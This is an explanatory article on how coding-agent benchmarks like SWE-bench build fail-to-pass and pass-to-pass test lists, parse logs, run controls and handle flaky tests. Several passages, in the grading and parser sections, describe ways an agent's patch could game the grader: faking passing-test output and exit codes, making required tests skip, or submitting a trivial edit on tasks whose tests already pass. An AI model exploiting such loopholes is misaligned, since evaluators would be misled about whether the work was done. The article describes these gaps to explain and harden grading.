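# Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests in the grading of coding agents, and the filtering of flaky tests

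## How tests before and after a fix are used to grade a code change

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read and edit a software project's files and run commands in it. Researchers measure how well these agents work by giving them problems that programmers have already solved in real projects, then running tests on the result. The problems come mostly from GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the history of their changes. A commit is one recorded state in that history. An issue is a bug report or feature request. To resolve it, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Most projects also have unit tests, short programs that call one piece of the code and check the result.

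*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set out the design that many later benchmarks follow. It splits each merged pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and a reference patch, which contains the remaining changes. The reference patch is the human-written fix, and many papers call it the gold patch. The agent receives the text of the issue and starts from the base commit, the state of the repository just before the fix. It gets neither patch, and it cannot see the tests it will have to pass, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Once the agent has finished, a grader applies the test patch and the agent's patch to the base commit and runs the tests. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

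Real projects contain tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the issue, so a list of passes and failures is not enough to tell whether a task is resolved. Benchmark builders therefore run the tests in advance on two versions of the code: the base commit with the test patch, and the same code with the reference patch added. They label each test by its two results.

### What each outcome is used for

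| Before the reference patch | After the reference patch | Name | Use in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Fail-to-pass (F2P) | Checks that a patch makes the requested change; every one must pass |
| Pass | Pass | Pass-to-pass (P2P) | Checks that a patch leaves existing behaviour intact; every one must pass |
| Pass | Fail | Pass-to-Fail (P2F) | None; some builders discard the whole task |
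| Fail | Fail | Fail-to-fail | None |
| Absent, or cannot run | Pass | None-to-pass (N2P) | Same as F2P, in benchmarks that record it |

A test is F2P or P2P only relative to two particular states of the code, as *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, states explicitly. The test's source code alone doesn't determine the label, because the same test can be F2P in one task and P2P in the next task from the same repository, once the first fix is in place.

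A P2F test in this table passes before the reference patch and fails after it. Jimenez and colleagues store the names of these tests and of the fail-to-fail tests, but leave both groups out of the grading. This is reasonable, since no agent should have to pass a test that the human fix fails, but other benchmarks are stricter. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance Seed that covers seven programming languages, excludes every pull request with a P2F test because the fix may have damaged something. Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) apply the same filter to mobile app tasks in *MobileDev-Bench*.

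The N2P row matters little in SWE-bench, where all tasks are in Python and the records have only two statuses, pass and fail. The test patch is applied before the first run, so a new test already exists at that point and fails. In languages such as Java and Kotlin, the whole program has to compile before any test can run. If a new test calls a function that only the reference patch supplies, compilation can fail, which prevents older tests from running too. Fakorede and colleagues found at least one N2P test in 348 of their 407 tasks (85.5%), but at least one F2P test in only 147 (36.1%). The average task had 31.1 N2P tests and 1.1 F2P tests.

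An N2P label is weaker evidence than an F2P label that a test checks the fix. Some tests that could not compile before the fix would have passed if they had compiled, so they check old behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues avoided a related problem by removing tasks whose tests failed before the fix with errors suggesting a missing name, since an agent is unlikely to guess what the original programmer called a new function.

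### The resolved rule

The rule that turns test outcomes into a verdict is short enough to write out. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) offers a convenient notation, in which R∘X means the code R after applying patch X, and exec(s, R) is the outcome of test s on that code: P for pass, or F for fail, which includes any error during the run. Let R be the base commit, T the test patch, G the reference patch and A the agent's patch. Then:

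- F2P = { s : exec(s, R∘T) = F and exec(s, R∘T∘G) = P }
- P2P = { s : exec(s, R∘T) = P and exec(s, R∘T∘G) = P }
- A is resolved if and only if exec(s, R∘T∘A) = P for every s in F2P ∪ P2P

There is no partial credit, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests gets the same verdict as one that passes none. Jimenez and colleagues count a listed test as failed if it does not appear in the output, and they give a score of zero to a patch that still cannot be applied after an automatic attempt to repair its format.

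If each test can only pass or fail, the two lists together contain exactly the tests that pass after the reference patch, so a single combined list would give the same verdict. Keeping the lists separate is still useful because it shows how a rejected patch went wrong. It also makes it possible to require that every task have at least one F2P test. Without one, an agent could resolve the task by changing nothing.

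"Resolved" means that a patch is plausible with respect to the listed tests, which does not establish that it is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which audits 33 studies of how researchers validate patches, calls a patch plausible if it passes a particular set of tests, and correct if the program then behaves as intended across everything it is meant to handle. OpenAI is therefore too generous in saying that an edit solves the issue if the F2P tests pass, and has not broken unrelated parts of the code if the P2P tests pass. An F2P test may cover only one example of the behaviour that the issue describes. It may also depend on some detail of the reference patch, such as the wording of a message, that another good solution would not share.

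The median SWE-bench task has one F2P test and 51 P2P tests. Only 40% of tasks have two or more F2P tests, so in the other 60%, a single test determines whether the agent is counted as having dealt with the issue.

### A worked example

A hypothetical repository has a Python function, `average(numbers)`, that returns `sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`. A user files an issue saying that `average([])` crashes with a division by zero and should return 0. The reference patch adds a line that returns 0 when the list is empty. The project has five tests, and the fifth downloads its list of numbers from a web server that the grader's isolated environment cannot reach.

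Three agents submit patches:

- Patch A changes the calculation to `sum(numbers) / max(len(numbers), 1)`. An empty list now gives 0 divided by 1, and every other list gives the same result as before.
- Patch B is almost identical, `sum(numbers) // max(len(numbers), 1)`, but the double slash makes Python round the result down to a whole number.
- Patch C is the empty patch.

| Test | Before | After reference patch | Label | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
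|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `average([])` is 0 | Fail | Pass | F2P | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2. `average([4])` is 4 | Pass | Pass | P2P | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. `average([2, 4])` is 3 | Pass | Pass | P2P | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. `average([1, 2])` is 1.5 | Pass | Pass | P2P | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 5. Average of downloaded list | Fail | Fail | Fail-to-fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Verdict | | | | Resolved | Not resolved | Not resolved |

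Patch A counts as resolved even though its code differs from the reference patch, because the grader compares only behaviour. If the grader ran only the F2P test, it would accept Patch B, which fixes the crash but gives the wrong result for every average that is not a whole number. If it ran only the P2P tests, it would accept Patch C. Test 5 fails in every run, so it doesn't affect the grade.

Patch B is not graded as resolved only because it fails test 4. Tests 2 and 3 also check that ordinary averages still work, but their answers happen to be whole numbers, so the rounding doesn't change them. If the project's programmers hadn't written test 4, the broken function would have passed.

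### Where the two lists come from

The pairing of failing and passing tests predates coding agents and comes from automated program repair, the use of software to search for bug fixes. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes a method that starts with a faulty program, a "negative" test that fails because of the bug, and a set of "positive" tests that pass and record what the program must keep doing. The method generates variants of the program by copying, swapping and deleting statements, selects for variants that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. It repaired ten C programs totaling 63,000 lines of code.

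Weimer and colleagues explain the need for positive tests with a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers but never stops when the first number is zero. One variant of it prints the second number and exits. For the inputs 0 and 55 it correctly prints 55, so it passes the negative test. For 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029, but the answer is 21, so a positive test with those inputs rules the variant out. Negative and positive tests correspond to F2P and P2P tests, but in this kind of repair the tests guide the search for a patch, whereas SWE-bench withholds its tests until the agent has finished. Wu and colleagues treat that distinction as central, because if a patch was selected for passing certain tests, passing them again is little further evidence that it is correct.

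Researchers then needed real bugs on which to compare repair methods. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) presented 357 bugs from five open-source Java programs, each with a test suite that exposes the bug. The collection has since grown to 854 active bugs from 17 projects. Every bug comes with a "triggering test", an older name for an F2P test, which fails before the fix and passes after it. The failure must not be random or depend on the order in which the tests run. *Bugs.jar* (Saha, Lyu and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 1,158 Java bugs, required both kinds of test, with at least one failing test that reveals the fault and at least one passing test to guard against regression, meaning damage to something that used to work.

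Tests from a project's history have a drawback that carried over to the later benchmarks. Developers usually commit them together with the fix, when they know more than the person who reported the bug. *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) compared tests extracted from 100 of the bug reports behind Defects4J with the tests that developers eventually committed. Developers had adopted only 20% of the users' tests as submitted. In one case, the user's test contained a single check on a text-handling function, and the developer kept it and added three more with different characters. In six other cases, the user's test still failed after the official fix. Repair tools produced fewer correct patches when they worked from the users' tests. An agent on SWE-bench is in a similar position, since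 it works from the issue, while the hidden tests can contain what the developer learned later.

SWE-bench brought the method to language models in October 2023. Its tasks were drawn from 93,139 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. Keeping only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files left 11,407. The tests were then run before and after each reference patch, and every task that failed to install or run, or that had no F2P test, was dropped. That left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original pull requests. Django, a web framework, accounts for 850 of these tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a later benchmark modeled on SWE-bench, keeps both definitions and the requirement of at least one F2P test.

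The last condition also limits the kinds of problems a benchmark can contain, because a fix is included only if someone wrote a test that detects the fault. *StatePortal* deals with the fixes this excludes, such as those for a game where a character visibly walks through a wall while all the project's tests still pass. A SWE-bench score does not measure how well an agent fixes such faults.

### Flaky tests and the all-pass rule

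The formal rule above treats exec(s, R) as a function, which means that the same test on the same code always gives the same outcome. Some tests, called flaky tests, can pass on one run and fail on another run of the same code.

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, a 2014 paper by Luo, Hariri and colleagues, describes a test from HBase, an open-source database. The test starts a server, sleeps for two seconds, and then checks that the server is online. Two seconds are usually enough, but if the network or the operating system delays the server a little longer, the test fails even though the code hasn't changed. The developers fixed this by having the test wait up to 180 seconds for the server to respond. Tests that don't wait properly for something else to finish were the most common kind in the study, accounting for 74 of the 161 cases whose cause the researchers could classify. The paper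 also reports that Google's testing system recorded about 1.6 million test failures a day, and that flaky tests caused 4.56% of them.

Programmers usually rerun a flaky test and accept it if it passes in any of several runs. When the resolved rule is applied to a single run, one chance failure is enough to reject a patch. Suppose a patch is correct, but each listed test i fails by chance with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The probability that the grader marks the patch as resolved is then the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), which shrinks with every flaky test on the list. For example, if only one listed test is flaky and it fails in 5% of runs, the grader will reject a correct patch 5% of the time.

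The more tests a patch must pass, the more likely a correct patch is to fail by chance. If every test failed by chance once in 10,000 runs, a correct patch would fail a typical SWE-bench list of 52 tests about 0.5% of the time. Multi-SWE-bench runs each project's full test suite, and its tasks from Vue, a JavaScript framework, have on average 2,920 tests that pass both before and after the fix. At the same rate of chance failure, a correct patch would fail these tasks about 25% of the time. These figures illustrate the effect of length and do not estimate any benchmark's error, because real flakiness is concentrated in a few tests.

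Chance can also put a test on the wrong list to begin with. Suppose that test 5 in the invented example can reach its web server after all, but that the server answers only half the time, whatever the code does. One run before the reference patch and one run after it can then end in any of the four combinations, each with a probability of one quarter:

- Fail, then fail: the grader ignores the test, and no harm is done.
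- Pass, then pass: the test becomes P2P, and Patch A, which is correct, now fails in half of all gradings.
- Fail, then pass: the test becomes F2P, as though it had something to do with empty lists, and Patch A again fails half the time.
- Pass, then fail: the test becomes P2F. SWE-bench would leave it out of the grading, and Multi-SWE-bench would discard the whole task.

Adding a test to the list can never turn a rejection into an acceptance, so the only harm a flaky test can do alongside reliable ones is to cause correct patches to be rejected. If the flaky test is the task's only F2P test, however, incorrect patches can be accepted. For example, if test 1 did not exist and test 5 had been put on the F2P list by chance, the empty patch would be graded as resolved half the time.

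## How the two test lists are made by running the reference patch

A script makes the two lists by comparing the test results before and after the reference patch. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues put every candidate pull request through these steps:

```
install the project at its base commit
apply the test patch
log_before = output of the test command
apply the reference patch
log_after  = output of the same test command
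if any step so far has failed: drop the task

if log_before contains ImportError or AttributeError: drop the task
before = parse(log_before)        # test name -> pass or fail
after  = parse(log_after)

F2P = names that fail in before and pass in after
P2P = names that pass in before and pass in after
if F2P is empty: drop the task
save F2P and P2P with the task
```

The pull request is split into two patches by file path. Any changed file whose path contains a word such as "test" or "testing" goes into the test patch, and everything else becomes the reference patch. About half of the candidates dropped out because a patch didn't apply or the project didn't install or run.

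Both runs use the same command in the same environment, so only the reference patch can change the result of a reliable test. The lists also depend on decisions that the pseudocode leaves out, the first of which is how to build the environment. An old version of a project needs the Python and library versions that were current at the time. Jimenez and colleagues built one environment by hand for each release of each project, following the installation instructions of the latest task from that release. A separate environment for every task would have been more reliable but too much work, and a single one per project would not have suited its older versions. This compromise can shorten the lists, because if a library is too new for an older task, the tests that depend on it fail in both runs and the script leaves them out.

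Later benchmarks automate more of this work and use containers, isolated file systems that hold the project and everything it needs to run. *Multi-SWE-bench* built a container for every pull request, based on the project's own configuration for automated testing. When a build failed, the team read the error messages, corrected the build instructions and tried again. They discarded pull requests whose builds they could not fix.

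### Which tests to run

The SWE-bench test command runs only the test files that the pull request changed. It runs every test in those files, both old and new, so the average task has about 121 listed tests.

This keeps each run short, but it limits what the P2P list can detect. Suppose the project with the `average` function also has a module that prints reports, with its own test file. Patch B, which rounds averages down, might put wrong numbers in the reports. If the pull request changed only the test file for `average`, the grader would never run the report tests that could catch the error.

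*Multi-SWE-bench* runs the whole suite, which catches more damage in code far from the patch. It also takes longer and makes it more likely that a correct patch will fail because of a flaky test.

### From a status to a pass or a fail

Test runners print text meant for programmers, so a benchmark needs a log parser, a piece of code that picks out the test names and their results. The original SWE-bench parsers reduced every result to pass or fail. The current ones, whose source code appears in SWE-bench's *Harness API*, distinguish five statuses, and the grader also has to deal with listed tests that are missing from the output. How it counts each case depends on the list and, for a few projects, on the parser:

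| Result with the agent's patch | F2P test | P2P test | Either list, in "fail-only" projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Failed, as expected | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Skipped | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Error | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Failed | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Missing from the output | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A runner skips a test when a condition isn't met, such as an optional library being installed. SWE-bench tolerates this for P2P tests because it doesn't count a skipped test as a regression. The stricter rule for F2P tests closes a loophole in the scoring. For each list, the grader divides the number of successes by the total number of successes and failures, and it returns a perfect score if both numbers are zero. If skipped F2P tests counted as neither, a patch that made all of them skip would be graded as resolved as long as the P2P tests still passed.

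An expected failure is a test that the project's programmers have marked as failing because of a known problem. Neither the test runner nor the grader treats its failure as a fault. When such a test unexpectedly passes in pytest, a common test runner for Python, pytest reports it as XPASS, which is not among the five statuses. The parser doesn't record it, so a test on one of the lists would count as missing, and the grader could reject a patch that happened to fix the known problem.

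The last column of the table applies to six JavaScript projects, including Chart.js and ESLint. The parser for ESLint, for example, extracts only the failures from the log, so the grader counts every other listed test as passed. According to a comment in the code, if a browser failed to launch and the tests never started, every F2P test would count as passed. The grader therefore also looks for a sign that the suite ran, such as a line with the number of passing tests, and does not grade the patch as resolved if it finds neither results nor such a sign.

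Parsers also differ in what they record. The Go parser records skipped tests, so a P2P test that the runner skips counts as a pass. The Rust parser records only "ok" and "FAILED", so a skipped test is missing from the results and the grader counts it as a failure. Maven, a build tool for Java, doesn't print the names of passing tests, so SWE-bench has to run each Java test in a separate command and check whether the build succeeded.

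Parsing mistakes can corrupt the lists even when every test is reliable. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, traced one such mistake to the way Django prints test results. If a test has a description, Django prints the test's name on one line and the description, followed by "ok", on the next. The parser took the text before "ok" as the test's name, so in one task the P2P list contains "Regression for #9362" instead of `test_immutable_content_type`. In another task, it misread 55 tests on the P2P list.

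A wrong name is often harmless, since the same parser reads the agent's log and makes the same mistake. But if two tests share a description, the parser keeps only one result for both, and if it misses a test, a patch can break that test and still pass. Yu and colleagues rewrote the parser and regenerated the lists for two subsets of SWE-bench. The lists changed for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set for cheaper testing, and for 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, which professional developers had screened. With the corrected parser, they also found 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that the original grader had marked as resolved.

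### Test names that change

The grader matches tests by name, so each test needs the same name in every run. Parameterised tests make this difficult. A programmer writes one test function and a list of inputs, and the runner creates a separate test for each input, usually with the input in the name, such as `test_read[a.txt]` and `test_read[b.txt]`. If the input is the path of a temporary file, the name can change between runs.

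SWE-bench handles these cases project by project. For Requests and Pylint, two Python projects, the parser shortens a path in a test's name to its last part, so that `test_read[/tmp/x81/a.txt]` becomes `test_read[/a.txt]`. For Quarto, a publishing system, the parser replaces the random names of temporary files with numbers in order of appearance. For Matplotlib, a plotting library, it replaces `MouseButton.LEFT` with `1`, so that two ways of printing the same value match.

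Spaces in test names cause the opposite problem, because two tests can end up recorded under one name. The basic pytest parser splits each line at the spaces and keeps only the piece after the status. `test_parse[red car]` and `test_parse[red bus]` both become `test_parse[red`, and the result that appears later in the log overwrites the earlier one. A patch that breaks only the first of these tests would still get a pass for both. Another version of the parser, used for Astropy, scikit-learn and Sphinx, keeps the whole name.

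A test name that changes between runs is easier to detect than a name shared by two tests. If a listed name never appears again, the grader counts the test as missing, and no patch can resolve the task, including the reference patch. Two tests merged under one name cause no visible problem as long as both pass.

### Tests that are missing before the fix

In Python, if a test file imports a function that doesn't exist until the reference patch is applied, running the file before then raises an ImportError, and none of its tests run. The filter against names that an agent would have to guess therefore checks the first log for ImportError and AttributeError, which Python raises when code tries to access an attribute that an object doesn't have.

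The filter is crude and removes some valid tasks. Many ordinary Python bugs cause an AttributeError, for instance when a function receives an empty value it wasn't written to handle. A good F2P test for such a bug fails with that error before the fix, so the filter removes the task. It also removes many requests for new functions, even when the issue names the function. SWE-bench therefore contains fewer tasks of both kinds than it would without the filter.

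The same filter would remove far more tasks in a compiled language, where one missing name can stop many tests at once. *Multi-SWE-bench* keeps these tasks and records more about each test. It runs the suite on the untouched base commit, then with the test patch added, and then with the reference patch added as well. It uses four statuses, including "none" for a test that doesn't appear in the log.

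The run on the untouched code can distinguish between two kinds of test that are absent after the test patch is applied and pass after the fix. If the test passed on the untouched code, it is an old test that temporarily failed to compile. If it was absent there too, it is new and much more likely to check the change that the issue asks for. The builders don't use this distinction in grading. Their lists include every test that passes after the fix, whether it failed, passed, was skipped or was absent just before the fix, and regardless of its result on the untouched code.

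The averages for five of the benchmark's projects show how much the labels depend on the language and its tools:

| Project | Tasks | Pass before the fix | Fail before | Absent before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vue (TypeScript) | 48 | 2,920.4 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GitHub CLI (Go) | 397 | 1,997.0 | 2.9 | 31.0 |
| jackson-databind (Java) | 42 | 2.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| Tokio (Rust) | 25 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 287.4 |
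| nlohmann/json (C++) | 55 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 42.9 |

All of these tests pass once the reference patch is in place, and "before" refers to the run with only the test patch. Vue has the expected proportions, with a few tests for the fix and thousands for everything else. In jackson-databind the proportions are reversed. The average fix there changes 35 lines and is unlikely to repair 74 separate tests. More likely, the new test code didn't compile without the fix, and the log showed the whole suite as failing. In Tokio, a similar problem would make the old tests disappear from the log instead. Most of the F2P tests in jackson-databind and most of the N2P tests in Tokio probably check old behaviour, so a long list of them doesn't show that the benchmark tests the fix thoroughly.

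*Multi-SWE-bench* also states that every pull request without at least one test that went from failed to passed was discarded, but its figures don't fit this rule. The 55 tasks from nlohmann/json have a rounded average of 0.0 such tests, which allows at most two in total, so at least 53 of the tasks have none. Presumably a change from absent to passed was also accepted, as it is in MobileDev-Bench, whereas *SWE-bench Goes Live!* requires a test that went from failed to passed.

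Accepting absent tests also lets in tests that depend on a name the agent has to guess, because automatically comparing two logs doesn't show whether the issue gave that name. Human annotators for *Multi-SWE-bench* judged how clear each issue was and how well the tests covered it, and 1,632 of the 2,456 tasks that had passed the automatic filters remained.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) addresses the mismatch between issues and tests by using new task descriptions. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, takes tasks from the commit histories of 140 Python projects and keeps the rule that new tests must fail before the developers' change and pass after it. A language model wrote each description from the new tests, with the original issue and the commit messages as aids, so the description can include any names and details the tests require. It is also less like what a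 real user would have written, because it draws on knowledge that only the person who fixed the bug had.

### Grading an agent's patch against the lists

Once the lists exist, the grader no longer needs the reference patch. It runs the tests with the agent's patch and looks up the saved names. The current SWE-bench grader proceeds as follows:

1. It starts a fresh container with the project at the base commit and tries to apply the agent's patch. If the standard command fails, it tries three more tolerant ones, restoring the original files before each attempt. The last will accept a patch even if some of the surrounding lines don't match.
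2. It runs a script that adds the test patch and executes the test command, with a time limit. Jimenez and colleagues had applied the test patch first and the agent's patch second.
3. It takes the part of the log between two markers, passes it to the project's parser, and obtains a status for each test.
4. It looks up every name on the two lists, counts the status as the table above shows, and applies the resolved rule.

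Between the last two steps, the grader checks that the log is believable, because an agent's patch can print lines that look like the results of passing tests. The grader compares the log with the test command's exit code, which is zero when everything went well. If the exit code is not zero but the log contains no failures, the patch doesn't count as resolved. A patch that faked both the lines and the exit code would pass this check.

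Some runs produce no verdict because the patch didn't apply, the container didn't start, or the time ran out. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists these separately as errors. The grader also searches the logs for signs that the environment caused the failure, such as running out of memory or an unreachable network. Tasks with either label still count toward the total, which keeps people from improving a score by excluding inconvenient tasks. However, an agent also loses the point when the failure came from the grading setup and had nothing to do with its patch.

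### The reference patch and the empty patch as controls

Builders can check a finished task by grading its reference patch, which must come out as resolved, and an empty patch, which must not. SWE-bench supports both checks. With the setting "gold", the grader runs every task's reference patch as though an agent had written it. In what the code calls "negative test mode", it skips the agent's patch and runs the tests on the unrepaired code.

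The lists contain only tests that passed with the reference patch, including at least one that failed without it, but they record what happened in one environment on one occasion. The controls show whether the finished grader, with its own container, parser and test command, still gives the same results. If the reference patch fails, a library may have changed since the builders made the lists, a test's name may be unstable, or a listed test may be flaky. If the empty patch passes, the F2P tests no longer detect the fault, or the grader is counting tests that never ran as successes. A single run of each control can easily miss a test that fails only occasionally, so some builders repeat the controls.

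SWE-bench counts empty patches separately and runs no tests on them, so an ordinary evaluation doesn't include an empty-patch control. If a task's tests all pass without any change, an agent that submits an empty patch still gets no credit, but an agent that adds a harmless comment to one file has its patch run and would be graded as having resolved the issue. Finding this defect beforehand requires deliberately running the tests without a patch.

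Anyone who repeats a control also has to avoid the grader's cache. SWE-bench stores each verdict under the name of the run and the task. If someone reuses a run name for the same task, the grader returns the old verdict without running any tests, even if the patch is different. Ten repetitions under one name would therefore give the same verdict and no more information than the first.

Cuadron and Gupta apply the reference-patch control more strictly than a benchmark of separate tasks requires. Each of their 280 chains consists of 20 consecutive requests to the same project, and the agent starts each request from the code it produced for the previous one. They fix the versions of all libraries, run the chain in a single container without network access, and release it only if the developers' patches pass every hidden test after each of the 20 steps. A test from the third request must therefore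 still pass after the developers' changes for the twentieth. Without this condition, a chain might contain two requirements that no code could satisfy together.

If a task passes both controls, at least one patch satisfies its tests, and an agent can't solve it by doing nothing. The controls don't establish that the grader will accept other correct patches. Suppose the issue about `average([])` had said only that the function should not crash. The reference patch returns 0, and test 1 checks for 0. Another programmer might reasonably return `None`, Python's empty value, to show that an empty list has no average. That patch does what the issue asks, but it fails test 1. Both controls still give the expected results, because the reference patch returns 0 and the empty patch crashes.

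The controls also do not show that the grader will reject wrong patches other than the empty one. Removing test 4 would let Patch B through but would not change the result of either control.

Grading patches written without seeing the reference patch gives some information about the cases in between. Cuadron and Gupta had two language models attempt each of their requests from the description alone, starting from the developers' code. Together, the models solved 78% of the requests in the released benchmark. For those requests, the hidden tests accept at least one patch written without knowledge of the original, which the reference-patch control can't show. The researchers checked the unsolved requests for behaviour that the tests required but the description omitted, then either rewrote the description or kept the request as difficult but fair. An unsolved request could still have tests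 that are too narrow, since a failure doesn't show whether the patch was wrong or merely different from what the tests check for.

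## How many repeated runs it takes to find a flaky test

Repeating the reference-patch control exposes a test as flaky if the test's results differ between runs. A test that gives the same result every time may be reliable, or it may be flaky but not have been run enough times to show it. Too few runs can't make a reliable test look flaky, so counts of flaky tests tend to be too low. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) proposes a correction for the same bias in reruns of failed database tests.

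### The chance of seeing both outcomes

Suppose a test fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. In n runs, it fails every time with probability pⁿ and passes every time with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Otherwise there is at least one pass and at least one failure, so the probability of detecting the flakiness is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate p | 3 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
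|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.0009 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 8.6% | about 3,300 |

When a test's failure rate p is small, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of detecting that the test is flaky. The formula is symmetrical, so a test that passes in only 1% of runs is as hard to detect as one that fails in 1%. The test that rarely passes is less of a danger to correct patches, because it will usually fail after the reference patch and be left off both the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists.

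### The effect on a whole task

If k flaky tests with failure rates p₁ to pₖ remain on a task's lists and fail independently, the grader rejects a correct patch with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

If a task has 20 tests that each fail independently at a rate of 0.0009, the chance that at least one fails in a grading run is 1 − 0.9991²⁰, or about 1.8%. If a benchmark had 500 such tasks and an agent solved them all, the grader would reject about nine correct patches in each evaluation. Running the tests three times beforehand would hardly help, since all 20 tests of a task would have a 95% chance of passing all three runs.

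A test that rarely fails is hard to identify as flaky, but it also rarely rejects a correct patch. If a test fails a given run with probability p, the chance that it passes all n filtering runs and then causes a false rejection during grading is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is largest when p = 1/(n + 1). After three runs, the worst case is a test that fails 25% of the time, which has a 10.5% chance of passing the filter and then rejecting a correct patch. After 20 runs, the worst case is a test that fails about 5% of the time, and the chance drops to 1.8%. After 100 runs, it is 0.4%. A few dozen runs therefore remove most of the risk from any single test, but the remaining risk can still add up on a task with thousands of listed tests.

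### How often real flaky tests fail

The rate of 0.0009 is the median for the core library of Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers, as measured by Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2026) in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*. The tests run on ordinary computers. The researchers ran the full test suite 10,000 times on each of 23 releases, with a clean container for every run and the tests always in the same order. This took about 70 years of processor time. Of 27,026 distinct tests, 62 were flaky.

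Of these 62 tests, 34 failed at most once in 1,000 runs, and four failed only once in 10,000. Another 13 failed in more than a tenth of the runs. Three runs would have a fair chance of finding a given test among the 13, but almost no chance of finding one among the 34.

Even 10,000 runs leave the rarest failure rates uncertain. For a test that failed once in those runs, Kim and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate with a lower end of about 0.000018. At that rate, it would take about 169,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

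In Java projects, too, the number of runs needed to find a flaky test varies widely. For *FlakeFlagger*, Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran the test suites of 24 projects 10,000 times each and found 811 flaky tests. They estimate that ten runs would have found 26% of them, 100 runs 45%, and 1,000 runs 67%. The shares differ greatly between projects. Ten runs would have found 71% of the flaky tests in Spring Boot, a web framework, while 1,000 runs would have found only 4% of those in WildFly, an application server. A benchmark that uses the same number of runs for every repository can therefore find most of the flaky tests in one and miss nearly all of them in another.

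In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021), Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues covered far more projects with fewer runs. They ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random orders, and 7,571 tests (0.86%) passed in some runs and failed in others. They estimate that it takes 170 runs to be 95% sure of exposing a typical flaky test whose result doesn't depend on test order. Ten runs would find no more than a third of such tests.

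The estimate of 170 runs is probably too low. It corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.7%, nearly 20 times the median in Qiskit. Some of that gap may come from differences between the projects, but the number of runs also differs, and 200 runs would detect a test with a failure rate of 0.09% only about one time in six. The estimate therefore applies to flaky tests that fail often enough to show up in 200 runs. Gruber and colleagues were still finding new flaky tests at almost the same rate after 150 runs, which suggests that many remained.

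### Causes, and which ones plain reruns miss

A plain rerun repeats the same command on the same machine. Whether it can expose a flaky test depends on what makes the result change:

| Cause | What makes the test fail | Do plain reruns find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test order | An earlier test changed something this test uses, or a test that should have prepared it didn't run | Not if the order is fixed |
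| Timing and concurrency | One part of the program finishes later than the test assumes | Sometimes, but rarely on an idle machine |
| Network | A server is slow or unreachable | Only if the connection changes between runs |
| Clock and date | The test runs at an awkward moment | Rarely, if the runs are close together |
| Randomness | The program makes an unlucky random choice | Yes, with enough runs |
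| CPU and memory limits | The program runs too slowly or runs out of memory | Only if the machine is near the limit |

Test order caused 59% of the flakiness that Gruber and colleagues found. In 3,168 cases, a test passed alone but could fail after another test had changed something they shared. In another 738, the test failed alone because it needed another test to run first. An order-dependent test usually gives the same result every time it runs in a given order, so its p is 0 or 1 and the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any number of runs. Kim and colleagues never changed the order, so their 62 tests don't include order-dependent ones.

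Order dependence harms a grader less than you would expect from its share of flaky tests, because a grader normally runs the tests in the same order every time. It becomes a problem when the order changes, for example because an agent adds tests to a project whose whole suite the grader runs, or because someone runs the tests in parallel to save time.

Another 28% of the flaky Python tests failed because of the machine or the installation, for example when a required library failed to download. The last 13% had other causes. Gruber and colleagues examined 100 of these tests by hand and attributed 42 to the network and 37 to randomness. Only six involved timing or concurrency, whereas poor waiting was the most common cause in the Java projects that Luo and colleagues studied.

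Randomness fits the formula better than any other cause, since each run draws new random values. In one of the Python projects, a test shuffles a deck of cards and checks that the top card has changed. A fair shuffle leaves the same card on top about 2% of the time, so three runs have about a 6% chance of showing that the test is flaky.

Small numerical differences are a less obvious cause of flaky tests. Gruber and colleagues left them out of their categories, reasoning that Python's arithmetic always gives the same answer, but Kim and colleagues suspect them in 30 of the 62 flaky Qiskit tests. In one family of tests, a matrix calculation differed between runs by about 0.0000000000000002, enough to fail a strict comparison. Both could be right if the variation comes from the compiled libraries that Python calls for such calculations. SWE-bench includes several scientific projects, where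 strict comparisons could matter more than in a web framework.

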